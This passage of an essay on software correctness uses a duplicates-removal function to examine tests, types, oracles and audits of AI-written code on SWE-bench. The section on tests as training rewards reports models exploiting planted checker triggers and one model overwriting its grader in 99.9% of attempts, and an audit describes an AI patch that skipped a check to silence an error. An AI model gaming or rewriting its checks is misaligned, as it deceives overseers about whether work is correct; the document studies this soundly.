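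The type still greatly reduces the number of tests needed. For a function that receives an equality test, Wadler's theorem holds for every relabelling that keeps different elements different. The result on [1,2,3,2,4] therefore determines the result on [7,8,9,8,5] and on every other list with the same pattern of repetition. Five positions allow only 52 such patterns, so 52 tests determine what the function does to every list of five integers, of which there are infinitely many. This proves a hypothesis of the kind Bernot described. Somebody still has to supply the 52 expected answers, and keep-one and drop-all differ on 51 of them.

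The guarantee depends on the language. Wadler shows that it fails if the language lets every generic function compare elements without recording this in the type, and that unrestricted recursion weakens it. Python does not enforce the guarantee, because a function can inspect any element it receives.

### Types that separate the two readings

Some languages let a programmer make a refinement type by attaching a condition to a type. If the condition on a function's result also mentions its input, the type is dependent. Such types can distinguish the readings. Below, the braces mean "lists ys such that", and count(n, ys) is the number of times n occurs in ys.

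```
keep_one : (xs : list of int) ->
    { ys : list of int | for every n,
        count(n, ys) = min(1, count(n, xs)) }

drop_all : (xs : list of int) ->
    { ys : list of int | for every n,
        count(n, ys) = (1 if count(n, xs) = 1, otherwise 0) }
```

For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the result [1,2,3,4] fits the first type and [1,3,4] fits the second. Because 1 occurs once in the input, the drop_all type requires it to occur exactly once in the result. The type therefore also rejects [1,1,3,4], which Lahiri's pair of postconditions allowed.

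Neither type fixes the order. A programmer could add that ys must keep elements in an order in which they appear in xs. For drop-all, that leaves only one acceptable result. For keep-one, it allows both [1,2,3,4], which keeps the first occurrence of 2, and [1,3,2,4], which keeps the later one, as the ACL2 function does. The programmer would have to add another condition to choose between them.

These types are postconditions written in a different place, and somebody still had to choose between "min(1, …)" and "1 if …, otherwise 0".

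### Rice's theorem and the choice of property

No algorithm can determine for every program whether it meets its specification. The general result is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

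The duplicates function shows how the proof works. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program removes duplicates on the keep-one reading. For any program M and any input to it, we could write a new program that runs M on that input, discards the result, and then correctly removes duplicates from its own list. The new program is correct if M finishes but wrong if M runs forever, because then it never returns anything. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether M finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input.

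Rice's theorem rules out a method that always finishes with the right verdict. People can still prove particular programs correct, and a tool can answer "don't know" or ask the programmer for help. Language designers can also avoid part of the difficulty by ensuring that every program finishes, as in the pure language that Wadler uses. However, nobody can write an interpreter in that language for itself or for most other programming languages.

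Correctness would depend on intent even without the limit set by Rice's theorem. A machine that could decide every property of every program would report that the program in the running example keeps one copy of each number and doesn't drop all repeated numbers. Both reports would be true, but neither would help a user who hadn't decided which behaviour to ask about. If the machine had to give every user the same verdict of "right" or "wrong", that verdict would be wrong either for the user who wants to keep one copy or for the user who wants to drop all repeated numbers.

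The ten-digit programs illustrate the separation, provided they always give an answer. A computer can decide any property of what such a program computes by running it on all 1,024 inputs, but this doesn't show which of the 2^1024 possible behaviours the user wants. Termination is the opposite case, because no algorithm can decide it in general, yet someone who asks for a function that removes duplicates hardly needs to say that it should finish.

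### The chance that a program which passed is right

When an AI system writes many candidate programs, a developer can use tests to choose among them. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, and suppose all of these pass. Let f be the share of wrong candidates that pass. Out of 1,000 candidates, 1,000 × p are right and pass, while 1,000 × (1 − p) × f are wrong and pass. The chance that a program which passed is right is therefore

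p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Share right (p) | Share of wrong ones that pass (f) | Right and passed, of 1,000 | Wrong and passed, of 1,000 | Chance that a program which passed is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 20 | about 10 | 67% |

The tests in the first two rows are equally strict, but a program that passes is much less likely to be correct in the second row because correct programs were rarer to begin with. A test suite that works well on easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones.

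Retrying until a program passes doesn't make the passing program more likely to be right, as long as the attempts are independent. Each attempt produces a right program with probability p, a wrong program that passes with probability (1 − p)f, and a rejected program with probability q = (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance of ending with a right program is p + qp + q²p + …, which equals p/(1 − q). Since 1 − q = p + (1 − p)f, this is the same formula as before. In the second row of the table, one attempt has a 12% chance of passing and fifty attempts have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one pass, but the first program to pass is still right only 17% of the time.

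The value of f depends on the user as well as on the tests. If no test list contains a repeated number, keep-one programs pass even when the user wants drop-all. If all the wrong candidates are keep-one programs, then f = 1 and the formula reduces to p, so the tests add nothing. If the tests instead require keep-one behavior, every program that is right for that user fails, contrary to the formula's assumption, and the chance that a passing program is right is zero.

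Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) introduced this analysis for language models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple Python problems, and ran them on much larger test suites for the same problems. Weaker models' passing programs failed the larger suites more often. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Such a model can't catch up with GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited computing power.

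When tasks vary in difficulty, programs that pass only after resampling are less likely to be right. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that need many attempts are mostly hard ones, where p is low. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple version of this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In their version, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, the rest are hard, with p = 0.13, and f is 0.25 for all tasks. With these values, the formula gives a program that passes on the first attempt an 84% chance of being right. The chance falls to 58% for a program that first passes on the second attempt and 42% for one that first passes on the third, and it continues to fall towards 37%.

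They also scored each correct program as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of 4, all four models in the comparison did best with at most five attempts, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. With a high enough penalty for false passes, the best number of attempts was zero. The false-pass rate rose steeply with more attempts for some models and gently for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

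The models in these experiments are now old. Better models have a higher p on the same tasks, but the formula still applies to them on any task hard enough to make p small. The assumption that attempts are independent is a bigger limitation, because coding agents usually read the failed test and revise their program. Revising can raise p if the failure reveals a misunderstanding, or raise f if the agent only patches the case that failed.

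### Tests as training rewards

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which became popular in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model writes several programs for a task and a checker runs them. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. This changes p, so the limit on resampling doesn't directly apply.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what should happen in a simplified model of this training. Let w be the share of wrong programs that the AI model writes, and let J be the rate at which right programs pass minus the rate at which wrong ones do. In the notation above, J = 1 − f. The share of wrong programs then changes at the rate

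−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, w shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, it stays put, and if J is negative, wrong programs take over. On this account, a checker that wrongly accepts half of all wrong programs slows the training down but still leads to a perfect model in the end.

That is far more hopeful than the result for resampling, and experiments support part of it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% for clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts at worst slow learning.

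Rising scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that a bias in the training algorithm could produce large gains on the same benchmark even when rewards were random.

The hopeful prediction assumes that errors are random, so a wrong program that passes once may well fail when tested again. But Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that real test suites accept the same wrong program every time. An f of 0.1 can mean that every wrong program passes a tenth of the time, or that a tenth of wrong programs always pass. The two are equivalent for choosing a program, but not for training. A wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a right one, so the reward does not steer training away from it.

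Zhang tested how much this matters by training a small coding model twice on the same 250 tasks. One run used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 different, automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points, but the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. Wrong programs that earned rewards already appeared in the untrained model's output, were common from the first training steps and didn't become more common, so the model mostly hadn't learned to exploit the tests.

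This is reassuring about ordinary gaps in tests, though only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. At that scale, using more than thirty times as many tests also gave the models almost no extra ability.

The damage is much greater when the model can find a reliable way to trigger false passes. Egashira and colleagues, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), planted such triggers in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of problems solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't collapse completely, and at 50% the model didn't exploit the trigger. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model could overwrite the program that graded it. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks.

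When a request is ambiguous, training can make a model worse for some users without any test failing. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, training converges on the one that the model gave most often at the start. For example, "remove duplicates" could mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or dropping every copy. If the tests never include a repeated number, both versions earn full reward, and a model that begins by favouring the first should end up writing only that one. A user who wants the second is then worse off than before the training.

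Replacing tests with a proof checker removes false passes only relative to the formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi note of the checker for Lean, a widely used proof language. A model rewarded for proving programs correct against Smith's first factoring specification could get full marks with a program that always returns 1 and C.

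## Studies of checks that need no statement of what the user wants

Someone has to write the expected result for a unit test and the formal statement for a proof. Other checks need neither, so a developer can run them on a program without knowing what it is for. These checks are the strongest support for the view that code can be judged without knowing what the user wants.

Barr and colleagues sort test oracles into four classes, according to where the verdict comes from.

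| Class | Source of the verdict | Example for a function that removes duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification | The result must satisfy Lahiri's pair of postconditions |
| Derived | Something else that already exists, such as an older version, the documentation or a record of earlier runs | The result must match that of the version being replaced |
| Implicit | General knowledge that applies to nearly every program | The function must not crash |
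| Human | A person who looks at the output | The user reads [1,2,3,4] and accepts or rejects it |

"The Oracle Problem in Software Testing: A Survey" counted 694 publications on test oracles between 1978 and 2012. Of these, 317 covered specified oracles, 245 derived oracles and 76 implicit oracles, while the other 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle. These counts are a poor guide to how often each kind is used, since every modern operating system applies an implicit oracle when it shuts down a program for accessing memory it doesn't own.

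A type checker combines two of the classes of test oracle, though it isn't strictly one itself because it works before the program runs. The rules of the language are the same for everyone, as with an implicit oracle. But programmers also write annotations that declare what kind of data a variable holds, and these are a small specification.

### Real bugs that a type checker would have caught

JavaScript doesn't make programmers declare types, but Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow add optional type annotations and a checker. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) studied how many bugs these tools could have prevented, using a random sample of 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added annotations around the faulty lines by hand, and ran both checkers. Each checker reported an error on 60 of the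 bugs, or 15%, and together they caught 63.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a function named addNumbers, which a programmer calls with the number 3 and the text "0". JavaScript converts the 3 to text, joins the two and prints "30". If both inputs are annotated as "number", either checker rejects the call. But JavaScript programmers often use the plus sign to join text, and apart from the function's name, nothing in the faulty program rules out that the programmer wanted to do so here. The researchers worked out what the programmer had wanted by reading the fix.

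The study allowed only annotations that fitted the correct program, because a wrong annotation can "detect" any bug. If somebody declares that the sum of two numbers is a true-or-false value, the checker will report an error even if the program is correct. The 15% is the share of bugs that a checker catches once somebody has declared the right kinds of data. These declarations are short, averaging 1.7 extra words or symbols per bug for Flow and 2.4 for TypeScript, not counting declarations for outside code. The checkers catch a few errors, such as reading a variable that doesn't exist, without any annotation.

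Defaults can also save users from stating some of what they want. TypeScript 2.0 introduced an option that forbids null, a marker for a missing value, wherever the programmer hasn't explicitly allowed it. The new version caught 60 of the bugs, while the previous one would have caught 38. Most programmers don't want missing values in most places, so TypeScript's designers could build in that preference once and have programmers declare the exceptions.

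Of the 337 bugs that neither checker caught, 78% were errors in implementing the specification. Among the rest, the largest group was text with the wrong content, such as a faulty web address, which has the same type as a working one. The sample excludes bugs that programmers caught before sharing their code. Many of those were probably type errors, so the study likely understates what checkers prevent.

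A checker can catch some bugs without leaving a project with fewer bugs overall. A 2022 paper with the same main title, *To Type or Not to Type*, compared whole projects and found that bug fixes made up about 21% of commits (recorded changes to the code) in TypeScript projects and 13% in JavaScript ones. This doesn't show that types cause bugs, because teams that choose TypeScript may build different software or label their fixes more carefully. Gao and colleagues changed only the annotations in each program, so their study is better evidence of what a checker can catch.

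### Type rules applied while a model writes

If type errors were a large part of what goes wrong in AI-written code, removing them should produce many more working programs. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this. A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Before accepting each token, the paper's system checks whether some continuation of the program could still pass TypeScript's type check. If none could, the model has to choose another token.

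In one case, a model had written "parseInt(num", where num is a number but parseInt expects text. The model was about to close the call, which would have been a type error. The system rejected this and steered the model to ".toString()", which converts the number to text.

When six models wrote programs from descriptions, the system cut compile errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, that share rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval.

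The gain is small mainly because few of the failures were compile errors. In Qwen's 636 attempts at the HumanEval problems, only 17 programs failed to compile, but about 130 failed the tests. Even if all 17 had become correct, seven eighths of the failures would have remained.

A program that compiles because of the constraint may still be wrong. On the two benchmarks together, the system made 21 more of Qwen's programs compile, and 15 of these passed their tests. For Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, the published figures imply that it made 99 more programs compile, of which only about 15 passed.

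In another of their cases, a model had to find the largest divisor of a number. It wrote a loop that returned a divisor if it found one and returned nothing otherwise. The type rules required a number in every case, so the system forced the model to add another statement, and it added "return 1". That was correct, but "return 7" would also have passed the type check.

The gain was much larger, at 37%, when Mündler and colleagues asked the models to repair programs that didn't compile.

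Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) retested the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* and got the opposite result. The models produced more working programs without the constraint in almost every setting. At the least random setting on HumanEval, Qwen passed 82.3% of the time without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The constraint system covers only part of TypeScript, so it rejects some valid code, such as a call to a function defined later in the program. When the system blocked what the models were about to write, they produced unlikely text instead, and some kept going until they ran out of time or tokens.

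The two results are compatible. Mündler and colleagues compensated for the parts of TypeScript missing from their constraint by keeping every program that compiled without it and applying it only to the rest, so it couldn't break a program that already worked. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint to every program. They also tested a syntax-only constraint that accepted all valid programs, which raised the share of working programs by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model but by only 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

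### Typed languages and coding agents in 2026

A coding agent runs the compiler and revises its program until the errors are gone, so a strict compiler gives it more feedback. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that Rust, a language with extensive checks before a program runs, is far more common than Java in its sample of new projects, and argues that the feedback from those checks makes Rust very good for agents. However, Rust's popularity doesn't show that programs written in it are more likely to be correct.

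The most direct comparison uses the same language with and without a type checker. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh (2026) asked Anthropic's coding agent to write a simplified version of Git, a tool that tracks changes to files, in two stages. Over 20 trials in plain Python, the agent passed all 40 test runs. It also passed all 40 when it had to fully annotate the code with types and satisfy the type checker mypy. With the checker, a trial took 125 seconds instead of 75 and cost $0.57 instead of $0.38.

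The tests could easily have missed an improvement, so this result is only weak evidence that the checker added nothing but expense. Dan Luu, a software engineer who examined the tests, found that two of them pass regardless of the value they are meant to check, and that many programs passed every test while leaving out large parts of the specification.

Luu gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, two much bigger tasks in a range of languages. One was to write a decoder for the compression format zstd, and the other was to write a version of the document converter Pandoc. On tests that the agents had not seen, neither the programs in typed languages nor those in untyped languages scored clearly higher.

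Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, ran five recent models on 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. All but Python require a program to pass a type check before it runs. Accuracy hardly depended on the language, except that one small model did much worse in OCaml. But on the same problem, models produced 28% to 69% more text in OCaml than in Python, partly because they kept writing programs that didn't compile. Type checking probably added little because the agents could see all the tests, and a type error that affects a tested case makes that test fail anyway.

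On larger tasks, the typed languages had both the highest and the lowest scores. *LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on substantial additions to existing software. On average across 28 agents, the code passed 48.5% of the tests for the new behaviour in C and C++, 46.3% in Rust, 31.7% in Python, 21.7% in TypeScript, 13.5% in Go and 6.0% in Java. The tasks differ between languages, so these figures can't isolate the effect of types, but they show no sign of a large effect.

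*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) offers some evidence for types from one company's codebase. While the company used Anthropic's Claude Opus, fixes made up 41.7% of the commits in TypeScript and 48.4% of those in Python. With 48 and 95 commits, that gap could easily be chance. After the company moved to a model running on its own machines, the shares rose to 63.3% and 86.8%. The paper's explanation is that TypeScript's compiler exposed many of the local model's mistakes while the agent was still working, whereas in Python they surfaced later and needed a separate fix. The TypeScript and Python parts of the codebase do different jobs, which could also explain some of the difference.

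Type checks seem to help most where the model is weak or the tests are few. The agents in these comparisons wrote their own type annotations, so the user didn't have to supply any. But an agent that has misread the request will declare types that fit its misreading, and ordinary types can't distinguish between readings such as keep-one and drop-all anyway.

### Crashes and silent memory errors

A crash is easier to recognise than a wrong answer, which affects what researchers can study. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs written by AI models, of which 52,669 didn't compile and 34,057 broke down while running. It left out programs that ran normally but gave wrong answers, because judging those would have meant working out what each program was supposed to do. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, so their errors are a poor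 guide to those of current models. But the study shows that an implicit oracle can scale to tens of thousands of programs, because compilers and runtime systems had already labelled every failure.

Fuzzing has the same advantage. A fuzzer generates random inputs, feeds them to a program and reports any that cause a crash. An ordinary test expectation applies to one input or a few, but the rule against crashing applies to nearly all of them, so a fuzzer can try millions of inputs without anyone working out the correct output for each. Fuzzers are less good at reaching code deep inside a program, because random text usually fails the first check that compares it with a particular word, and the code behind that check never runs.

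Some of the worst errors don't cause a crash. A C program that writes past the end of an array may overwrite neighbouring data and carry on. Memory-error detectors such as AddressSanitizer change how the compiler builds the program. They put forbidden zones around each block of memory and add a check before each access, so the program stops when it tries to access a forbidden zone. Other detectors look for memory leaks, where a program has lost track of memory without releasing it.

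Probably no user wants a program to write past the end of an array. The C standard does not define what such a program does next, so nobody can rely on its behavior, even if it happens to do the right thing today. A tool can identify errors of this kind without being told what the user wants.

Crashes are less clear-cut, because somebody has to decide which inputs the program should handle. Suppose a fuzzer gives the keep-one program a list of lists, such as [[1],[1]]. Python doesn't allow a list as a dictionary key, so the program stops with an error. The request was for a function that handles integers, so this is a fault only if the user expects the function to handle other data too.

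Somebody also has to decide what the program should do instead of crashing. A developer could stop the fuzzer from reporting the error by catching it and returning an empty list, but a user who passed in the wrong data would then lose it without warning, which is usually worse than a crash. Payroll software that reads a corrupted file should probably stop rather than continue with guessed data. Barr and colleagues note that behaviour that is abnormal in one system can be normal in another, and that people even want crashes from systems built to find them.

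### Contradictions within the code

Dawson Engler and colleagues at Stanford found a way to look for errors beyond crashes without asking anyone for rules. Their 2001 paper, *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, starts from the observation that code reveals what its programmer assumed. When a function follows a pointer (a variable holding a memory address), its programmer has assumed that the pointer isn't null. If the function then tests whether the pointer is null, that implies it might be, and a tool can report the conflict without knowing which assumption is true. One Linux driver tested a pointer and, when it was null, followed it to get details for an error message.

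Other assumptions can be inferred only from what programmers usually do. If they follow a call to "lock" with a call to "unlock" 999 times out of 1,000, the one exception is probably a mistake. Engler and colleagues ranked such exceptions by how consistently the rest of the code followed the pattern. They found hundreds of bugs in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD this way.

The method infers its standard from the programmers' own code, so it depends on their intent but doesn't require anyone to state it. Programmers still have to resolve each contradiction. If a function follows a pointer and then checks whether it is null, they can guard the first line or delete the check, depending on whether the pointer should ever be null. Code that departs from the programmers' usual pattern may also be deliberate. And the tool can't detect errors in a program that is consistently wrong. The keep-one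 program, for example, contains no contradiction, whether or not it does what the user wanted.

The tool Daikon derives rules from a program's behaviour instead of its text, by recording many runs and listing conditions that held in all of them. For the keep-one program, these might include "every number in the input appears in the result". If a later version violates that condition, a developer gets a warning, which is useful if the old behaviour was right. But Daikon would find conditions for a drop-all program just as readily, so somebody has to review the list and remove the wrong ones. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misjudged half of the incorrect conditions Daikon had inferred for a set of Java programs.

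### Comparison with a second program

Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows, so nobody can write down the expected result. For these cases, according to Barr and colleagues, the computer scientists Davis and Weyuker proposed a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently. A tool runs both versions on the same inputs and reports any difference, a method now usually called differential testing.

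Suppose the tool compares the keep-one program with the ACL2 function, which keeps the last copy of a repeated number instead of the first. It reports a mismatch on [1,2,3,2,4], and the tester has to decide whether order matters. If it doesn't, sorting both results before comparing them removes the false alarm.

A drop-all program would also disagree with the keep-one program on this list. Few people would call that difference unimportant, but the comparison can't show which program is wrong. Two keep-one programs that preserve the same order would agree on every list, even if the user wanted drop-all.

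With three or more versions of a program, a tool can take a majority vote, as some fault-tolerant systems do while they run. Voting works well against mistakes that only one team makes. When the request is ambiguous, voting only selects the most common interpretation, which doesn't help a user who meant something else.

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes an input systematically and checks that the output changes as it should. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes e^x, where e is about 2.718. Hardly anyone knows the value of e^0.3 offhand, but e^a × e^−a equals 1 for every a, so the program's results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1 (apart from rounding). The check is partial, because a program that computes 2^x or always returns 1 would also pass.

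Such relations don't have to involve arithmetic. Researchers have tested Google and Yahoo! with the rule that a search for "A or B" should return at least as many pages as a search for A alone. They needed no list of the pages each search ought to find.

Whoever chooses the relation supplies some of the intent. Two relations for the duplicates function look equally harmless:

- Running the function on its own result should change nothing. This holds for keep-one and for drop-all, so a tester can use it without choosing between them.
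- Joining a second copy of the input to the first should leave the result unchanged. This holds for the keep-one program. A correct drop-all program fails, because every number now occurs at least twice and the result is the empty list.

A tester who writes the second relation has chosen the keep-one reading, perhaps without noticing.

The second program is most often an older version of the first. In regression testing, a developer checks that a change hasn't broken what already worked, assuming the old version was right. Barr and colleagues distinguish three situations. A bug fix doesn't change the requirements, so the old oracle still applies. A new feature adds requirements for cases that the old oracle didn't cover. When the requirements themselves change, the old and new oracles must give different verdicts on at least one case. If a team deliberately switches its function from keep-one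 to drop-all, a regression test will fail on every list with a repeated number until somebody updates the test. It would fail on the same lists if an AI agent had made the switch by mistake.

### Rebuilding video games from the finished program

An old program is an almost ideal standard for checking an exact copy of it. In matching decompilation, hobbyists take the machine code of a finished game and write source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, describes doing this for Snowboard Kids 2, a 1999 racing game. The new C code has to be compiled with the same compiler and settings as the original.

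Checking a match doesn't require knowing what the function is for, so AI agents can work unattended. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes a short script that repeatedly gives Anthropic's Claude the next function to match, records the output and waits if it reaches a usage limit. Willison (2025) drew attention to this system in a post of the same name. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* reports that Claude Code rebuilt 51% of Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game.

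By October 2026, 404 Media had reported that hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct commercial games, work that once took teams of volunteers years. In *Decompilation on Steroids*, TechSpot (2026) explained that the task suits AI agents because they can check the result automatically against the original.

The check is stronger than any test suite because identical machine code behaves identically on the same console for every sequence of inputs. In the scheme of Krentsel and colleagues, it closes the evaluation gap completely without a specification, a proof or any expected results.

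Even here, matching the bytes doesn't guarantee everything that people want. Willison quotes Lewis's view that the source should not only reproduce the machine code but also resemble what a developer of the period might plausibly have written. C compilers commonly let programmers embed machine instructions in the source, so a file containing only the original instructions would match perfectly but be useless to anyone who wanted to understand the game. The comparison also can't test the names of variables and functions, most of which leave no trace in the machine code.

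The original's bugs have to be kept too, since a version without them wouldn't match. That suits someone who wants to preserve the game as it was, but someone who wants to play it on a modern computer needs different machine code. They can't use the exact comparison, so they have to decide which differences from the original are acceptable. For example, the old console may have slowed down when the screen was crowded, and a player might see that as a fault to fix or as part of the game.

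## Audits of code that passed its tests, using stronger tests

Most software has no standard as complete as the original machine code that a rebuilt game can be checked against. Developers mostly rely on tests that cover a few inputs. Researchers can measure how much those tests miss by running stricter tests on programs that have already passed. The share that still passes is a rough estimate of the chance that a program that passed the original tests is correct. Most of these audits use answers to coding benchmarks, because the tests and many of the answers are public.

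### How a coding benchmark grades an answer

SWE-bench, from 2023, is a widely used benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Each task comes from a real change to one of 12 open-source Python projects, in which a developer fixed a reported problem, called an issue, and added or changed some tests. The AI agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. It doesn't see those tests or the developer's fix, which serves as the reference patch.

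A grading program applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second group passes both before and after the developer's fix, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything. If every test passes, the patch counts as correct without anyone having to read it.

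Some of the original SWE-bench issues were too vague to have one right answer, and some tests rejected good fixes. OpenAI therefore had experienced developers review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and kept 500, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable set. Since the reviewers had already removed the tasks they recognised as unfair, SWE-bench Verified should be a favourable case for automatic grading.

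### More tests for small functions

Audits of this kind began with much smaller programs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, a tool they used to extend HumanEval, the set of Python problems that includes the duplicates task. EvalPlus takes some inputs from a language model and produces many more by altering existing ones, such as by removing or repeating an item in a list. *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) of how researchers judge patches, reports that EvalPlus filters out inputs that a function isn't meant to handle. EvalPlus then runs a reference solution on the remaining inputs and uses the results as the expected outputs.

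Suppose a test gives the duplicates function the list [1,2,3]. A program that keeps one copy of each repeated item and a program that drops every copy both return the list unchanged. Repeating the last item gives [1,2,3,3], for which the first program returns [1,2,3] and a reference solution that drops every copy returns [1,2]. The first program fails this new test, and nobody had to work out the expected result by hand. But whoever wrote the reference solution chose to drop every copy.

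EvalPlus increased the number of HumanEval tests about 80-fold. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) reports that Liu and colleagues tried the new tests on 14 models, including GPT-4. Another survey, *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), reports that pass rates fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average. The models are old, but the functions were short and self-contained, which should make them the easiest kind to test thoroughly.

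### More tests for real projects

A patch to a large project can break code far from the lines it changes. SWE-bench often doesn't detect this because it runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the projects' other existing tests on 877 patches that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They ignored failures that concerned only coding style, such as trailing spaces. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

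Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that the developers' own tests would miss, by comparing each patch's behaviour with that of the reference. Their tool, PatchDiff, works in four steps:

1. It finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that run code changed by either patch.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
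3. If the test doesn't separate the patches and fails with both, it asks the model to repair the test.
4. It runs each successful test 20 times with each patch, to remove tests whose results vary by chance.

In one task, a geometry program wrongly rejected ordinary points, but only when the user had turned off automatic evaluation of expressions. The error message said that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The reference patch repaired the check for imaginary numbers. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which got rid of the message. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the reference patch rejected and the AI's patch accepted.

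PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The developers' full set of tests had missed 215 of these. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand to see which differences were errors. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 right, and could not tell for the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour on which the patches differed.

One of the undecided cases concerned a plotting library that crashed when users saved a figure to a file. Both patches stopped the crash, which was all that the person who reported the issue had asked for. After the figure was reloaded, its drawing surface was still available with the reference patch but empty with the AI's patch.

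From the 22 wrong patches, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. This estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. Counting them all as wrong, the same calculation gives about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing what the users wanted.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (*UTBoost*, 2025) also compared AI patches with the reference patches. They had GPT-4o write new tests, ran them on both patches, and reviewed by hand the cases where the results differed. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in its inputs x and y. The original test removed a value from both. A new test removed one only from x, and an AI patch that had passed the original test stopped with an error.

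An audit found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 15.7% of the patches that had passed the original tests in Verified and 28.4% in Lite.

They also found that the grading program often misread test log entries that ran over more than one line, so it counted some failing patches as passing. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite. Together, the new tests and the corrected grader exposed 345 wrong patches and changed the positions of 11 of the 45 agents ranked on Verified and 18 of the 44 on Lite.

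### How the number of wrong patches grows with the tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found far more errors in the same benchmark. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified, its tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%, while UTBoost's tests rejected 105. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

They first had a language model write tests, including some for code near the patch that no test had run. Then they had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and wrote further tests to reject any that still got through. Running more of the code raised the number of tasks on which the new tests caught at least one patch only from 190 to 198, whereas the tests aimed at wrong patches raised it to 251.

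Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests were also faulty, because they required details found only in the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

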